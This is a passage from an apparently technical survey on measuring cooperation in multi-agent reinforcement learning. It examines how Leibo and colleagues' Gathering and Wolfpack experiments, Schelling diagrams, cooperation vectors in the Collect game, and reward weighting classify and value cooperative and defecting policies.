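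A remark after the definition explains how to fill the two sets. Together they need not contain every possible policy, because cooperativeness in sequential behaviour "is usually a graded property". Leibo and colleagues therefore start from a social behaviour metric, which assigns each policy π a number α(π), and cut it in two places. If the metric measures aggressiveness, then

$$\alpha(\pi)<\alpha_c \iff \pi\in\Pi^C,\qquad \alpha(\pi)>\alpha_d \iff \pi\in\Pi^D$$

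Suppose α is the share of steps on which an agent fires at its rival, with thresholds of α_c = 0.02 for cooperation and α_d = 0.10 for defection. An agent that fires on 1% of steps cooperates, and one that fires on 15% defects. An agent that fires on 5% counts as neither, so the payoff matrix excludes it. Because of this gap, a small error in measuring α cannot turn a cooperator into a defector. But agents that fire on 11% and 60% of steps both count as defectors. Leibo and colleagues give no rule for choosing the thresholds, and moving them changes which policies determine the four payoffs.

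### Gathering

In the first of their games, Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples. An apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent that takes two hits drops out of the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples alone until the rival returns. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side.

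Leibo and colleagues treat frequent firing as defection. Their metric is the number of times an agent fires, divided by the number of steps on which both agents are in play. An agent that fires 30 times in an episode with 600 such steps scores 0.05. Without this division, an agent could look peaceful merely because its rival was out of play. The metric also counts shots that miss and shots fired at random. Late in training, an agent still acts at random on a tenth of its steps, and firing is one of eight actions, so even an agent that never fires on purpose fires about once in eighty steps.

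The experimenters varied how fast apples grew back and how long a hit kept an agent out of the game, and trained agents for 40 million steps (40,000 episodes) in each environment. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate of firing did change with further training, it almost always rose.

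To find out what kind of dilemma this was, Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoff matrix in four steps:

1. They put policies from environments with plentiful apples and short removals into Π^C, and policies from environments with scarce apples and long removals into Π^D.
2. They drew a cooperative and a defecting policy for each player.
3. They matched these policies against each other for an episode and entered the rewards in the corresponding cells of the matrix.
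4. They repeated the draw until the averages in the cells settled.

This procedure gave one matrix for each combination of apple growth and removal time. It is a form of empirical game-theoretic analysis, which builds a small game from simulation data. Researchers developed the method in the early 2000s for problems such as bidding in auctions, where they could simulate strategies but could not write down the payoffs (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*).

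Most of the Gathering matrices that satisfied the inequalities were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take every apple. The fear arises because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does, which makes S lower than P.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. A wolf that captures the prey alone earns a small reward, but if both wolves are within the radius, each earns a larger one, on the reasoning that two wolves can better defend the carcass from scavengers.

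The metric here is two minus the average number of wolves per capture, which equals the share of captures made by a lone wolf. If that share is *p*, the average is *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*. The metric is 0 when the wolves always hunt together and 1 when they always hunt alone.

Leibo and colleagues found that raising either the bonus for joint captures or the capture radius led to more wolves per capture, which they interpret as more cooperation. Part of the radius's effect is probably mechanical. If one wolf is five squares away when the other makes the catch, it counts as a lone capture with a radius of three but a joint capture with a radius of six, even though the wolves behaved identically. The bonus does not have this problem because it changes only the reward for a joint capture.

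The wolves learned two ways of cooperating. In one, they first found each other and then hunted as a pair. In the other, a wolf tracked down the prey and waited for its partner before attacking. The metric gives both the same score.

To compute the payoff matrices, Leibo and colleagues took the policies in Π^C from environments with a large radius and bonus, and those in Π^D from environments with a small radius and bonus. Some of the resulting games were Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts or Chicken, depending on the setting. Others were not social dilemmas, either because mutual cooperation yielded no higher payoff than mutual defection or because there was neither greed nor fear.

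### How the learner matters

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues changed the agents as well as the environment. They again tracked firing in Gathering and lone captures in Wolfpack.

| Change in the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor (more weight on the future) | more firing | more lone captures |
| Larger store of past experience | less firing | fewer lone captures |
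| Larger neural network | more firing | fewer lone captures |

In Gathering, patience favours aggression, because firing takes time now and benefits the agent only later, when the rival is gone. This reverses the effect of patience in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where it supports cooperation because a patient player cares about future retaliation. An apple 50 steps away is worth about 0.6 of an apple now with a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 0.005 with a factor of 0.9, so the less patient agent has almost nothing to gain from removing its rival. When apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them, even patient agents do not learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues offer no similar explanation for Wolfpack.

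The store of experience held either 100,000 or 1,000,000 past steps. A larger store gives an agent more examples of how its partner behaves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that these extra examples help more with dodging the beam than with aiming it in Gathering, and help the wolves coordinate in Wolfpack.

A larger network made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, an article for general readers by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), reports that the effect in Gathering held at every level of scarcity. The proposed explanation is that a larger network lets agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering, collecting apples peacefully requires almost no attention to the other agent, while hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it means adjusting to a partner.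 This explanation fits the results, but Leibo and colleagues infer the difficulty of each behaviour from the rules of the games and do not measure it separately.

### Similar matrices, different games

Their main argument rests on this contrast. The same change to the agents makes cooperation more common in one game and rarer in the other, even though both games can produce the payoff matrix of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who modelled each game by its matrix would therefore expect similar results. A payoff matrix records the value of having a policy, but not how hard the policy is to learn, whether it requires coordination, or whether a partner intent on defecting makes it impossible to practise.

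Different payoffs alone could not have predicted the result, because nothing in a payoff matrix corresponds to the size of a neural network. Still, the two games may share only a type of matrix. A Prisoner's Dilemma with a lot of greed and little fear may well differ from one with the opposite mix, and Leibo and colleagues do not compare settings in which all four payoffs match.

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, built eight versions of a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. In every version, two agents that reach the stag together earn 25 each, an agent that reaches it alone loses 1, and a plant is worth 2. The versions differ only in whether the agents and the stag start in fixed or random places, and in whether the stag walks toward the nearest agent or wanders at random. Agents learned to hunt together most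 of the time in five versions, but foraged almost exclusively in the other three, all of which had a wandering stag.

Cooperation was possible in those three versions. Agents that Yasir and colleagues first trained with no reward for plants learned to hunt, and after the plants regained their value, they still hunted often enough to earn far more than foragers. A single controller that moved both agents to maximise their combined reward also did poorly in these versions, which suggests that the difficulty was largely in learning. Fear of a partner's defection cannot explain the controller's failure, because it chose both agents' moves.

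Yasir and colleagues conclude that several versions can map to the same payoff matrix and still lead to very different strategies. Their evidence is incomplete because they estimated matrices only for the three versions where ordinary training led to foraging. The matrices are still useful as examples of empirical payoff matrices. Each cell below gives player 1's average reward over 5,000 episodes, followed by player 2's.

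| Starting places (the stag always wanders) | R | P | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed | 15.29 / 15.26 | 1.98 / 1.99 | 0.49 / 0.24 | 2.02 / 1.88 |
| Random for the agents only | 10.76 / 10.81 | 1.93 / 1.89 | 0.45 / 0.59 | 1.95 / 1.89 |
| Random for the agents and the stag | 8.38 / 8.37 | 1.95 / 1.87 | 0.42 / 0.33 | 1.96 / 1.87 |

All three rows are Stag Hunts, because R is far above T (no greed) and P is above S (fear).

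Leibo and colleagues noted that the most efficient form of cooperation in Gathering may require coordination, so that two agents do not head for the same apple. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write policies as computer programs for a ten-agent version of the game in which every agent ran the same program. When the models received feedback on measures such as equality and peace as well as reward, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked. Programs refined on reward alone used elaborate combat routines. In this setting, the group's total reward was nearly the same either way (4.59 against 4.58 apples per step with the stronger model).

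### Sorting policies without thresholds

The definition requires two thresholds on a metric, but in their experiments Leibo and colleagues instead sort policies by the environment in which the agents trained. Agents from the two kinds of environment did differ in aggressiveness, so the labels are not arbitrary. But Leibo and colleagues report no cut-off values, and under their procedure an unusually peaceful policy would still be in Π^D if it came from a harsh environment.

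Sorting policies by training environment also means that the groups differ in experience. The same policies supply the payoffs for every environment, including ones unlike those they trained in. An agent that learned among plentiful apples has had little practice at dodging beams. When it meets an aggressive rival in a scarce environment, it may do badly because it is peaceful, because it is unprepared, or both. Some of what appears in the matrix as fear may therefore be inexperience. Comparing peaceful and aggressive policies that trained in the same environment would remove this problem, but a threshold on the metric alone would not.

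Most later researchers have also created their cooperators and defectors by design. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) did so in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* by restricting what some agents could do. In their game Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply, and the defectors are agents that cannot clean. In Harvest, overpicked patches never recover, and the cooperators are agents that cannot pick apples where few remain. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) applies a version of this procedure to language models. All five players are copies of GPT-6-Luna, and the cooperators and defectors differ only in the instruction that describes their role.

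Some studies use explicit cut-offs, though usually one instead of two. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) sorts people who played Cleanup by how many steps they spent contributing in an episode. A statistical method for finding natural breaks placed the boundary at 76 steps, and participants were classed as cooperators above it and defectors below it, with no category in between. The boundary is explicit and repeatable, but the method would find a best place to divide the data even if people's contributions varied smoothly.

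In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), language models play a game in which they harvest a shared resource. Cooperative policies aim for the highest harvest that the resource can sustain, and defecting policies exceed it on average. This cut-off has a more substantive basis because crossing it changes what happens to the resource, but a policy slightly above it still gets the same label as one that harvests everything.

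Whatever the cut-off, the metric has to suit the game. Firing a beam is a sensible sign of defection in Gathering, where apples grow back on a fixed schedule. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar game in which apples grow back faster when more of them are left nearby. As the agents learned to shoot each other more, the group's harvest recovered from a collapse, because agents that were out of the game could not overpick. Late in training, the average reward was highest when seven players did not shoot and the rest did. How rarely a policy fires is therefore not a reliable measure of how much it helps the group in that game.

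### More players and unequal players

The definition covers only two players. With five players and two kinds of policy, a full table has 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Perolat and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues replace the table with a Schelling diagram, which plots the average reward of a cooperator and of a defector against the number of other players who cooperate. For five players, the diagram needs only ten values. Greed means that defecting yields a higher reward when enough of the others cooperate, and fear means that it yields a higher reward when few do. The *OpenSocialJax* version of Cleanup, for example, has greed but no fear. A lone cleaner gets a higher reward than a player in a group where nobody cleans, because without cleaning there are no apples.

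Both the matrix and the diagram treat players as interchangeable. The 2017 definition uses a single number, R(*s*), for each player's payoff from mutual cooperation, which makes sense only if those payoffs are equal. Du and colleagues, including Leibo, acknowledge that the formal definitions apply to symmetrical games. Even in a symmetrical game, separately trained policies may not do equally well. In Yasir and colleagues' Stag Hunt with all starting positions fixed, the lone cooperator averaged 0.49 as player 1 but 0.24 as player 2.

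Differences in the players' circumstances matter more. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner confesses and the other keeps silent, the confessor gets five years and the other gets three, so the defector looks like the victim if we compare only their sentences. The paper corrects the definition by giving each player separate values of R, P, S and T and requiring the inequalities to hold for each player. Both prisoners meet this requirement, with payoffs, in that order, of −1, −2, −3 and 0 for one and −6, −7, −8 and −5 for the other.

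The repair does not change the rest of the method. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) had already extended the underlying analysis to players with different strategies and payoffs. The assumption of symmetry is therefore more a limitation of the 2017 definition's wording than of the idea behind it.

### What two classes leave out

The loss of gradation is harder to repair. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge intermediate policies by stressing that cooperativeness comes in degrees, but their table includes only two classes. Hughes and colleagues' definition for larger groups excludes intermediate policies entirely, because it writes the set of policies as the union of the two classes.

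Policies with the same label can also behave differently. In the Stag Hunt of Yasir and colleagues, a successful joint hunt pays 25 and everything else pays 2 or less, so the average rewards give a rough estimate of how often the "cooperative" pairs caught the stag. By that estimate, they caught it in about 60% of episodes when all starting places were fixed, but in only about a third when all were random. If cooperation required a joint hunt in at least half of all episodes, the policies from the random version would not qualify.

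Nor do the payoffs at the two extremes determine what happens in between. Consider again the two snowdrift games of Sasaki and Okada, with full investment as cooperation and no investment as defection:

| | R | P | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population that merges | 3.6 | 0 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Population that splits | 3.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

Both matrices are games of Chicken with nearly proportional payoffs, but one population settles at half investment while the other divides into high and low contributors. This difference depends entirely on the curves between the extremes, which the matrices omit. If a researcher tabulates only cooperative and defecting policies, the table could leave out the policy with the highest payoff.

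All empirical games share this limitation. Wellman and colleagues point out that such a game usually covers only some of the available strategies and takes its payoffs from noisy data. Tuyls and colleagues calculated how many samples a researcher needs for a close enough approximation, but more samples make the four cells more accurate without adding policies. If mutual defection is an equilibrium of the empirical matrix, no player gains by switching to the cooperative policy, but a third policy might still do better.

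In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) say that it is hard to assess how far a policy cooperates because cooperation comes in degrees. Their definition keeps separate sets of cooperating and defecting policies, but it requires that the players' total reward rise whenever one of them switches from defecting to cooperating. In their experiments, they avoid classifying individual policies by training one group of agents to maximise the total reward and treating any other group as fully cooperative if it earns about as much. This standard needs no beam count or harvest limit, but it applies to the group, so it does not show which agent is responsible for a shortfall.

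The best defence of the 2017 method is that it did not need a complete theory of degrees of cooperation. Leibo and colleagues set out to describe the social effects of a given learning rule, not to find the best policy or predict every equilibrium. For that purpose, the matrix need only show that clearly different kinds of behaviour in the game create the incentives of a social dilemma, which it does. The findings on scarcity, discounting, experience and network size come from the beam-use rate and the share of lone captures, so they do not depend on the matrix or on any threshold. Leibo and colleagues report both measures as continuous quantities, including where the two games differ.

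In the research paper, they say the agents model only the part of cooperative behaviour that comes from habit, not deliberation. In the article for general readers, they call the agents an approximation to the rational agent of economics. The narrower claim fits the results better, because an agent whose network is too small to learn to aim has not considered aggression and rejected it.

The metrics can rank policies that fall between the thresholds, but they do not measure how well such a policy performs against a partner whose policy also falls between them. Measuring that requires a value for every combination of degrees of cooperation, which later researchers supplied.

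## Valuing a policy by everyone's degrees of cooperation

A fisher who spares the nursery ground helps everyone else in the bay, but a trader can bring a full box to one partner and a half-empty one to another, so a single number cannot describe how cooperative the trader is. Le Gléau and colleagues therefore give each agent a separate degree of cooperation toward every agent in the game, and make each agent's value a function of everyone's degrees. They call this a slight extension of Leibo and colleagues' cooperative policies. It removes the two thresholds and gives a value to meetings between partial cooperators.

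### Cooperation vectors and the function G

Let $c_{ij}$ be agent *i*'s degree of cooperation toward agent *j*. Agent *i*'s cooperation vector lists these degrees, one for each agent in the game, and the vectors of all the agents stack into a matrix of degrees. With three agents it might be

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0\\0&1&1\\0.2&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row shows the degrees of cooperation one agent gives, and each column shows the degrees one agent receives. Agent 1 cooperates halfway with agent 2 and not at all with agent 3, although agent 3 cooperates slightly with agent 1. An agent's degree toward itself is 1 by convention, so a game with N agents has N(N − 1) degrees to choose, or two for two agents and twelve for four.

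Each vector labels a policy. The policy $\pi^i_{C_i}$ is the one with which agent *i* treats the others to the degrees in its vector $C_i$. If every agent follows the policy that matches its vector, starting from state *s*, agent *i* can expect the value

$$G^{(i)}(C,s)=V_i^{\vec\pi}(s),\qquad \vec\pi=\big(\pi^1_{C_1},\dots,\pi^N_{C_N}\big)$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary discounted sum of rewards. G indexes this sum by every agent's degrees of cooperation, so a researcher can ask what happens to agent 1 if agent 2 raises its degree toward agent 3 from 0.4 to 0.5.

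With two agents, the empirical payoff matrix of Leibo and colleagues reappears at the corners of G, where every degree is 0 or 1:

| Agent 1's degree toward agent 2 | Agent 2's degree toward agent 1 | Agent 1's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | R(*s*) |
| 1 | 0 | S(*s*) |
| 0 | 1 | T(*s*) |
| 0 | 0 | P(*s*) |

G can take any shape between the corners. It may be the weighted average that Verhoeff used, or it may curve like the payoffs in the snowdrift game.

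In their earlier dilemma without states, Le Gléau and colleagues chose the shape themselves. Every pair of players plays Verhoeff's continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, and a player's total payoff is the sum over its partners:

$$V_i=\sum_{j\neq i}p(c_{ij},c_{ji})$$

Here *p* is Verhoeff's payoff formula, which gives G in this game without simulation. This requires assuming that what passes between players 2 and 3 does not affect player 1. A separate graph caps how far each player can cooperate with each other player. If the cap from player 2 to player 1 is zero, player 2 can choose a degree of 1 and still have no effect. In a Markov game, the environment imposes such limits by itself.

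### What G takes for granted

The notation assumes that a policy exists for every vector. Le Gléau and colleagues say they define these policies "empirically" and assume that agents can generate them, but they train policies only for vectors of zeros and ones. Some vectors may have no matching policy. In Cleanup, for example, an agent cannot clean the shared water for one neighbour without cleaning it for the others, so no policy could match a vector with a 1 for one neighbour and a 0 for another.

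G also requires the vector to determine the value, which is a stronger condition. Suppose two agents each help a partner on half the steps of a 500-step game. One helps on every other step, and the other only on the first 250. Both might reasonably get a degree of 0.5. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the early helper delivers about 92% of the value of constant help, and the steady helper about half. A researcher could average over all the policies that share a vector, much as Leibo and colleagues averaged over policies with the same label, but the result would depend on which policies were included.

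Finally, an agent's degrees must stay the same whatever the others do. Tit-for-tat has no fixed cooperation vector, because it cooperates fully with a cooperator and not at all with a defector. Le Gléau and colleagues handle reciprocity at a higher level, using a tit-for-tat rule to choose a vector, running the matching policy for a few steps, and then choosing again. G gives the value of keeping to one set of degrees, not of a strategy that keeps changing them.

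### Help that cannot be returned

A separate degree for each partner makes it possible to define a dilemma in which nobody can repay the agent that helps them. Take a ring of at least three agents, numbered so that agent *k* can help agent *k* + 1 and the last can help the first. A Markov game is a circular sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, it contains a ring in which four conditions hold for every *k*:

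| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $G^{(k)}$ is constant in $c_{k+1,k}$ | The agent that *k* helps cannot help *k* back. |
| 2 | $G^{(k)}$ increases with $c_{k-1,k}$ | Agent *k* gains when the agent before it cooperates. |
| 3 | $G^{(k)}$ decreases with $c_{k,k+1}$ | Agent *k* loses by cooperating. |
| 4 | $\dfrac{\partial G^{(k)}}{\partial c_{k,k+1}}+\dfrac{\partial G^{(k+1)}}{\partial c_{k,k+1}}>0$ for some matrix of degrees | At some point, a little more help is worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver. |

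The ring need not include everyone in the game.

Le Gléau and colleagues label the second condition greed and the third fear, but greed usually means T − R and fear usually means P − S. Both measure what a player gains by lowering its own degree of cooperation, so both belong under the third condition. If an agent always loses by cooperating, both are positive.

This matters for the remark that, without the first condition, the others also describe the classic two-player dilemma. They do describe the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Chicken (no fear) and the Stag Hunt (no greed) fail the third condition.

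The fourth condition is weaker than it looks. Le Gléau and colleagues illustrate circular dilemmas with agents who own items of different colours. The first item of a colour is worth 4 to its owner, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. Suppose each agent in a ring has four items of a colour that the next agent lacks, and everyone passes the same number along:

| Items each agent passes on | Value given up | Value received | Net gain |
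|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If a degree of 1 means giving everything away, all four conditions hold, but full cooperation leaves everyone no better off than full defection. This violates the first requirement in Leibo and colleagues' definition, that R exceed P. The requirement is met if a degree of 1 instead means passing on two items, the equal exchange that Le Gléau and colleagues regard as the best outcome. Because the four conditions allow either scale, anyone using them has to check separately that full cooperation leaves everyone better off than full defection.

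### Coins in a ring

Le Gléau and colleagues built a game called Collect that let them control who can help whom. Each of four agents has its own colour and moves around its own room on a grid. When any agent collects a coin, the agent of that coin's colour receives 2 points. An agent loses 1 point for collecting a coin of another colour. Coins left long enough disappear at random, and a new coin replaces each one that disappears or is collected, so the number in a room stays fixed. A table of probabilities determines which colours appear in which room, and the experimenters can change it between or during games.

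In the circular version, agent A's room contains only B's coins, B's room only C's, C's room only D's, and D's room only A's. An agent that cares only about its own reward has no reason to pick up anything.

Let *m* be the number of coins that a fully cooperative agent collects per step, and let a degree of cooperation be the share of that number that an agent actually collects. Agent A loses 1 point for each of B's coins it collects, and gains 2 for each of its own coins that D collects. Its average reward per step is therefore

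$$G_A=m\,(2\,c_{DA}-c_{AB})$$

The same formula holds for the others, shifted around the ring. If the agents collect at a steady rate, discounting multiplies every payoff by the same constant, 1/(1 − γ). In units of *m*, the payoffs are:

| Degrees of cooperation | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| All at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
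| A at 0, the others at 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

All four conditions hold. A's reward does not depend on B's degree toward A, because B's room contains none of A's coins. A's reward rises by 2*m* for each unit of D's cooperation and falls by *m* for each unit of A's own. The positive-sum condition holds at every matrix of degrees, since each added unit of cooperation lowers the giver's reward by *m* and raises the receiver's by 2*m*.

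The last row shows why defection is harder to punish in a ring than in a pair. A's defection hurts B, but B cannot hurt A in return. If B stops collecting too, B's payoff rises from −1 to 0 and C's falls from 1 to −1, while A still earns 2. A loses its advantage only when D stops collecting.

Experiments by Le Gléau and colleagues provide a test of the formula. Their group of unconditional cooperators together earned 67.8 hundredths of a point per step, which makes *m* about 17 hundredths. By the formula, an agent should gain *m* by defecting among cooperators and lose *m* by cooperating among defectors. They measured a gain of 17.8 hundredths, with a wide spread of 8.4, and a loss of 15.2, with a spread of 0.5. The formula describes the structure of the payoffs well, although the loss is about a tenth smaller than predicted.

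Calculating G is this simple only because each room contains coins of a single colour. In another version, all four colours are equally likely in every room. An agent that clears away someone else's coin still loses 1 point, but it also makes room for a new coin, which has a one in four chance of being the agent's own colour and worth 2 points. That chance offsets up to half of the lost point, depending on how soon the old coin would have disappeared anyway. Calculating G for a mixed room therefore requires simulation or a more careful derivation.

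### Counting cooperators

Hughes and colleagues extended the two-player definition differently, by keeping two kinds of policy and counting how many players use each. Their definition is based on the Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which Perolat and colleagues had already introduced to multi-agent reinforcement learning.

In the notation of *OpenSocialJax*, its two curves are *C*(*x*) for cooperators and *D*(*x*) for defectors, where *x* is the number of other players who cooperate. A game with N players is a sequential social dilemma if:

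1. *C*(N − 1) > *D*(0), the counterpart of R > P.
2. *C*(N − 1) > *C*(0), the counterpart of R > S.
3. *D*(*x*) > *C*(*x*) when *x* is small (fear), or when *x* is large (greed), or both.

Hughes and colleagues call such a dilemma intertemporal if a defecting policy always earns the most over a short enough period, as overfishing does.

It is important that *x* leaves out the player who is choosing. Hughes and colleagues define the symbols in their conditions by the total number of cooperators. Under that definition, one condition refers to the average reward of cooperators in a group that has none. The test for greed would also wrongly suggest that the Stag Hunt involves greed, because in a two-player game with one cooperator in total, it would compare the defector's T with the cooperator's S. Their worked examples instead compare a player's two options while everyone else's choices stay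 fixed.

The curves can show thresholds that games between two players cannot. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) plots the diagrams for nine games, using cooperators trained on the whole group's reward and defectors trained on their individual rewards. In the open version of Harvest, a single defector does severe damage by picking patches bare. In a version that splits the orchard between two rooms, severe damage takes more than one defector, because a lone defector that has stripped one room must first find its way into the other. In Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three cooperators clean the river.

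The slopes of the curves show how each additional cooperator changes the rewards. Perolat and colleagues compared agents that shoot their rivals with agents that do not. After 500 training episodes, each additional peaceful agent lowered everyone's reward. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents were peaceful, adding another raised the rewards of the remaining shooters and lowered those of the peaceful agents. The method also applies to differences other than cooperation and defection. Perolat and colleagues drew diagrams for fast and slow agents, patient and impatient ones, and agents with large and small networks.

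### One diagram for two different games

Du and colleagues state the assumptions behind a Schelling diagram: each player makes a binary choice, and payoffs depend only on that choice and on how many others cooperate. Collect violates the second assumption because A's payoff depends on whether D cooperates, not on how many agents do.

It is still possible to draw a diagram for Collect by averaging over which agents cooperate. If *x* of the other three do, the one who can help A is among them with probability *x*/3. In units of *m*, this gives *C*(*x*) = 2*x*/3 − 1 and *D*(*x*) = 2*x*/3:

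| Other agents who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of a cooperator | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Reward of a defector | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |

The table correctly shows a dilemma with both greed and fear. But if we rearrange the coins so that A and C can help each other, and so can B and D, each agent's coins are still held by one other agent, so the averages do not change. The ring and the two pairs therefore have the same diagram.

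The two games nevertheless call for different kinds of agreement. Du and colleagues define the minimum viable coalition as the smallest number of cooperators at which each of them does better than under universal defection. In the ring, all four agents must cooperate, because with only three cooperators, the one that depends on the defector earns −1. In the paired game, two are enough, because partners can help each other and earn 1 apiece whatever the other pair does. The diagram's averages wrongly give three for both games, since a cooperator with two cooperating companions earns 1/3 on average.

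Le Gléau and colleagues call the approach of Hughes and colleagues "one-vs-all-others" and argue that treating players separately allows a particular free rider to be identified. In the matrix of degrees, a free rider's row is all zeros except for its degree toward itself. The matrix also distinguishes an agent that helps everyone a little from one that helps a single friend as much as it can.

### The cost of more detail

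Every combination of policies needs its own simulations. If each of *n* players has *q* policies available, there are $q^n$ combinations. If the players are interchangeable, only the number using each policy matters, and Wellman and colleagues give the smaller count $\binom{n+q-1}{n}$. For four agents, this gives:

| Representation | Policies per agent | Combinations | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
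| Schelling diagram | 2 | 5 | whether cooperating pays, given how many others do |
| All assignments of "cooperator" and "defector" | 2 | 16 | which agents cooperate |
| One degree per agent in steps of 0.25, with interchangeable agents | 5 | 70 | partial cooperation |
| Cooperation vectors of zeros and ones | 8 | 4,096 | who helps whom |
| Cooperation vectors in steps of 0.25 | 125 | 244,140,625 | who helps whom, and how much |

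A Schelling diagram requires few enough episodes to be practical even when each episode takes a lot of computation. In each of its two games, *OpenSocialJax* tested only six team compositions of five language-model players, with three episodes of five trials per composition. The cooperators changed places between episodes to even out any advantage of position. At 30 episodes per combination, a diagram for four agents takes 150 episodes, while the full set of zero-one vectors takes 122,880. The full set also requires each agent to have a policy for every vector, and Le Gléau and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed to train these policies grows exponentially with the number of agents.

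Researchers can evaluate fewer combinations by using what is already known about who can help whom. In the circular version of Collect, only one of each agent's three degrees has any effect, which reduces the 4,096 combinations to 16. A narrower question also requires fewer evaluations. To check whether a particular matrix of degrees is a Nash equilibrium among the zero-one vectors, a researcher needs to evaluate only that matrix and the 28 others in which a single agent has switched to a different vector.

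A researcher can also estimate the values for some degrees of cooperation and interpolate the rest. Wellman and colleagues suggest this approach for an auction game in which each bidder offers a fixed fraction of what an item would add to its winnings. They simulate fractions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and suggest interpolating the payoffs for 0.4. A degree of cooperation is also a number between 0 and 1, so payoffs can be interpolated in the same way. In the circular Collect game, interpolating between 0 and 1 gives the exact answer because G is linear in each degree. In the snowdrift game whose population merges, the same interpolation would underestimate the payoff when everyone invests half.

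The strongest simplifying assumption is that the effects of all the degrees add together, as they do in the ring of coins. Four agents then require only thirteen combinations: one in which everybody defects, and twelve in which a single degree rises to 1. This assumption would fail in the Clean Up game of Guo and colleagues, where a single cleaner cannot get the river clean enough for apples to grow. If we raised one agent's cooperation at a time, we would wrongly conclude that cleaning never helps anyone, even though three agents cleaning together can feed the whole group.

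## Training or blending policies to a chosen degree

Filling in G requires a policy for each degree of cooperation. Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise reward and have no setting for cooperativeness, so researchers have adjusted something else, such as the supply of apples or the reward an agent trains on, and treated its value as the degree of cooperation. How closely behaviour follows that value depends on the method and the game.

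### Changing the training environment

Leibo and colleagues obtained peaceful and aggressive policies by training agents where apples were plentiful or scarce. Intermediate levels of scarcity could produce intermediate degrees of cooperation, but each level would need its own training run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) object in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that the researcher has to understand the environment well enough to know which settings encourage cooperation, and has to be able to change those settings, which may be impossible without access to the game engine. Scarcity also changes both agents' incentives at once, so it can't be used to set each agent's degree of cooperation separately.

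### Weighting other agents' rewards

Wang and colleagues prefer to leave the game alone and change the reward that each agent trains on. In a two-player game, agent *i* trains on

$$r_i'=r_i+w\,r_j$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the rewards from the game and *w*, the reward weight, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent learns to maximise its own reward, and at 1 it learns to maximise the total. Le Gléau and colleagues extend this to any number of agents by using the cooperation vector itself as the list of weights, so that agent *i* trains on $\sum_j c_{ij}\,r_j$.

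Wang and colleagues also use a joint version that trains both agents as a single learner, so neither faces a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. The learner chooses both agents' moves to maximise $a_1r_1+a_2r_2$. Here a *lower* weight on an agent's own reward makes that agent more cooperative. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give agent 1 the same incentives as a reward weight of 1/3.

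The joint learner produces probabilities for pairs of moves. To get one agent's policy, Wang and colleagues sum these probabilities over the other agent's moves, which removes any coordination between the two. Suppose the joint policy sends the first agent left and the second right half the time, and does the reverse the other half. Each agent's separate policy then picks left or right with equal probability, so the agents go the same way half the time.

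Every version requires the other agents' rewards during training. A researcher running the simulation has them, but an agent learning alongside unfamiliar agents usually does not. *SocialDriveGen* (2025), which generates traffic scenarios, notes that drivers cannot normally observe where another driver wants to go, so their concern for others is limited to what they can infer, such as safety and comfort. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) seeks cooperation without observing others' rewards.

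### Why a weight of 0.4 may produce no cooperation

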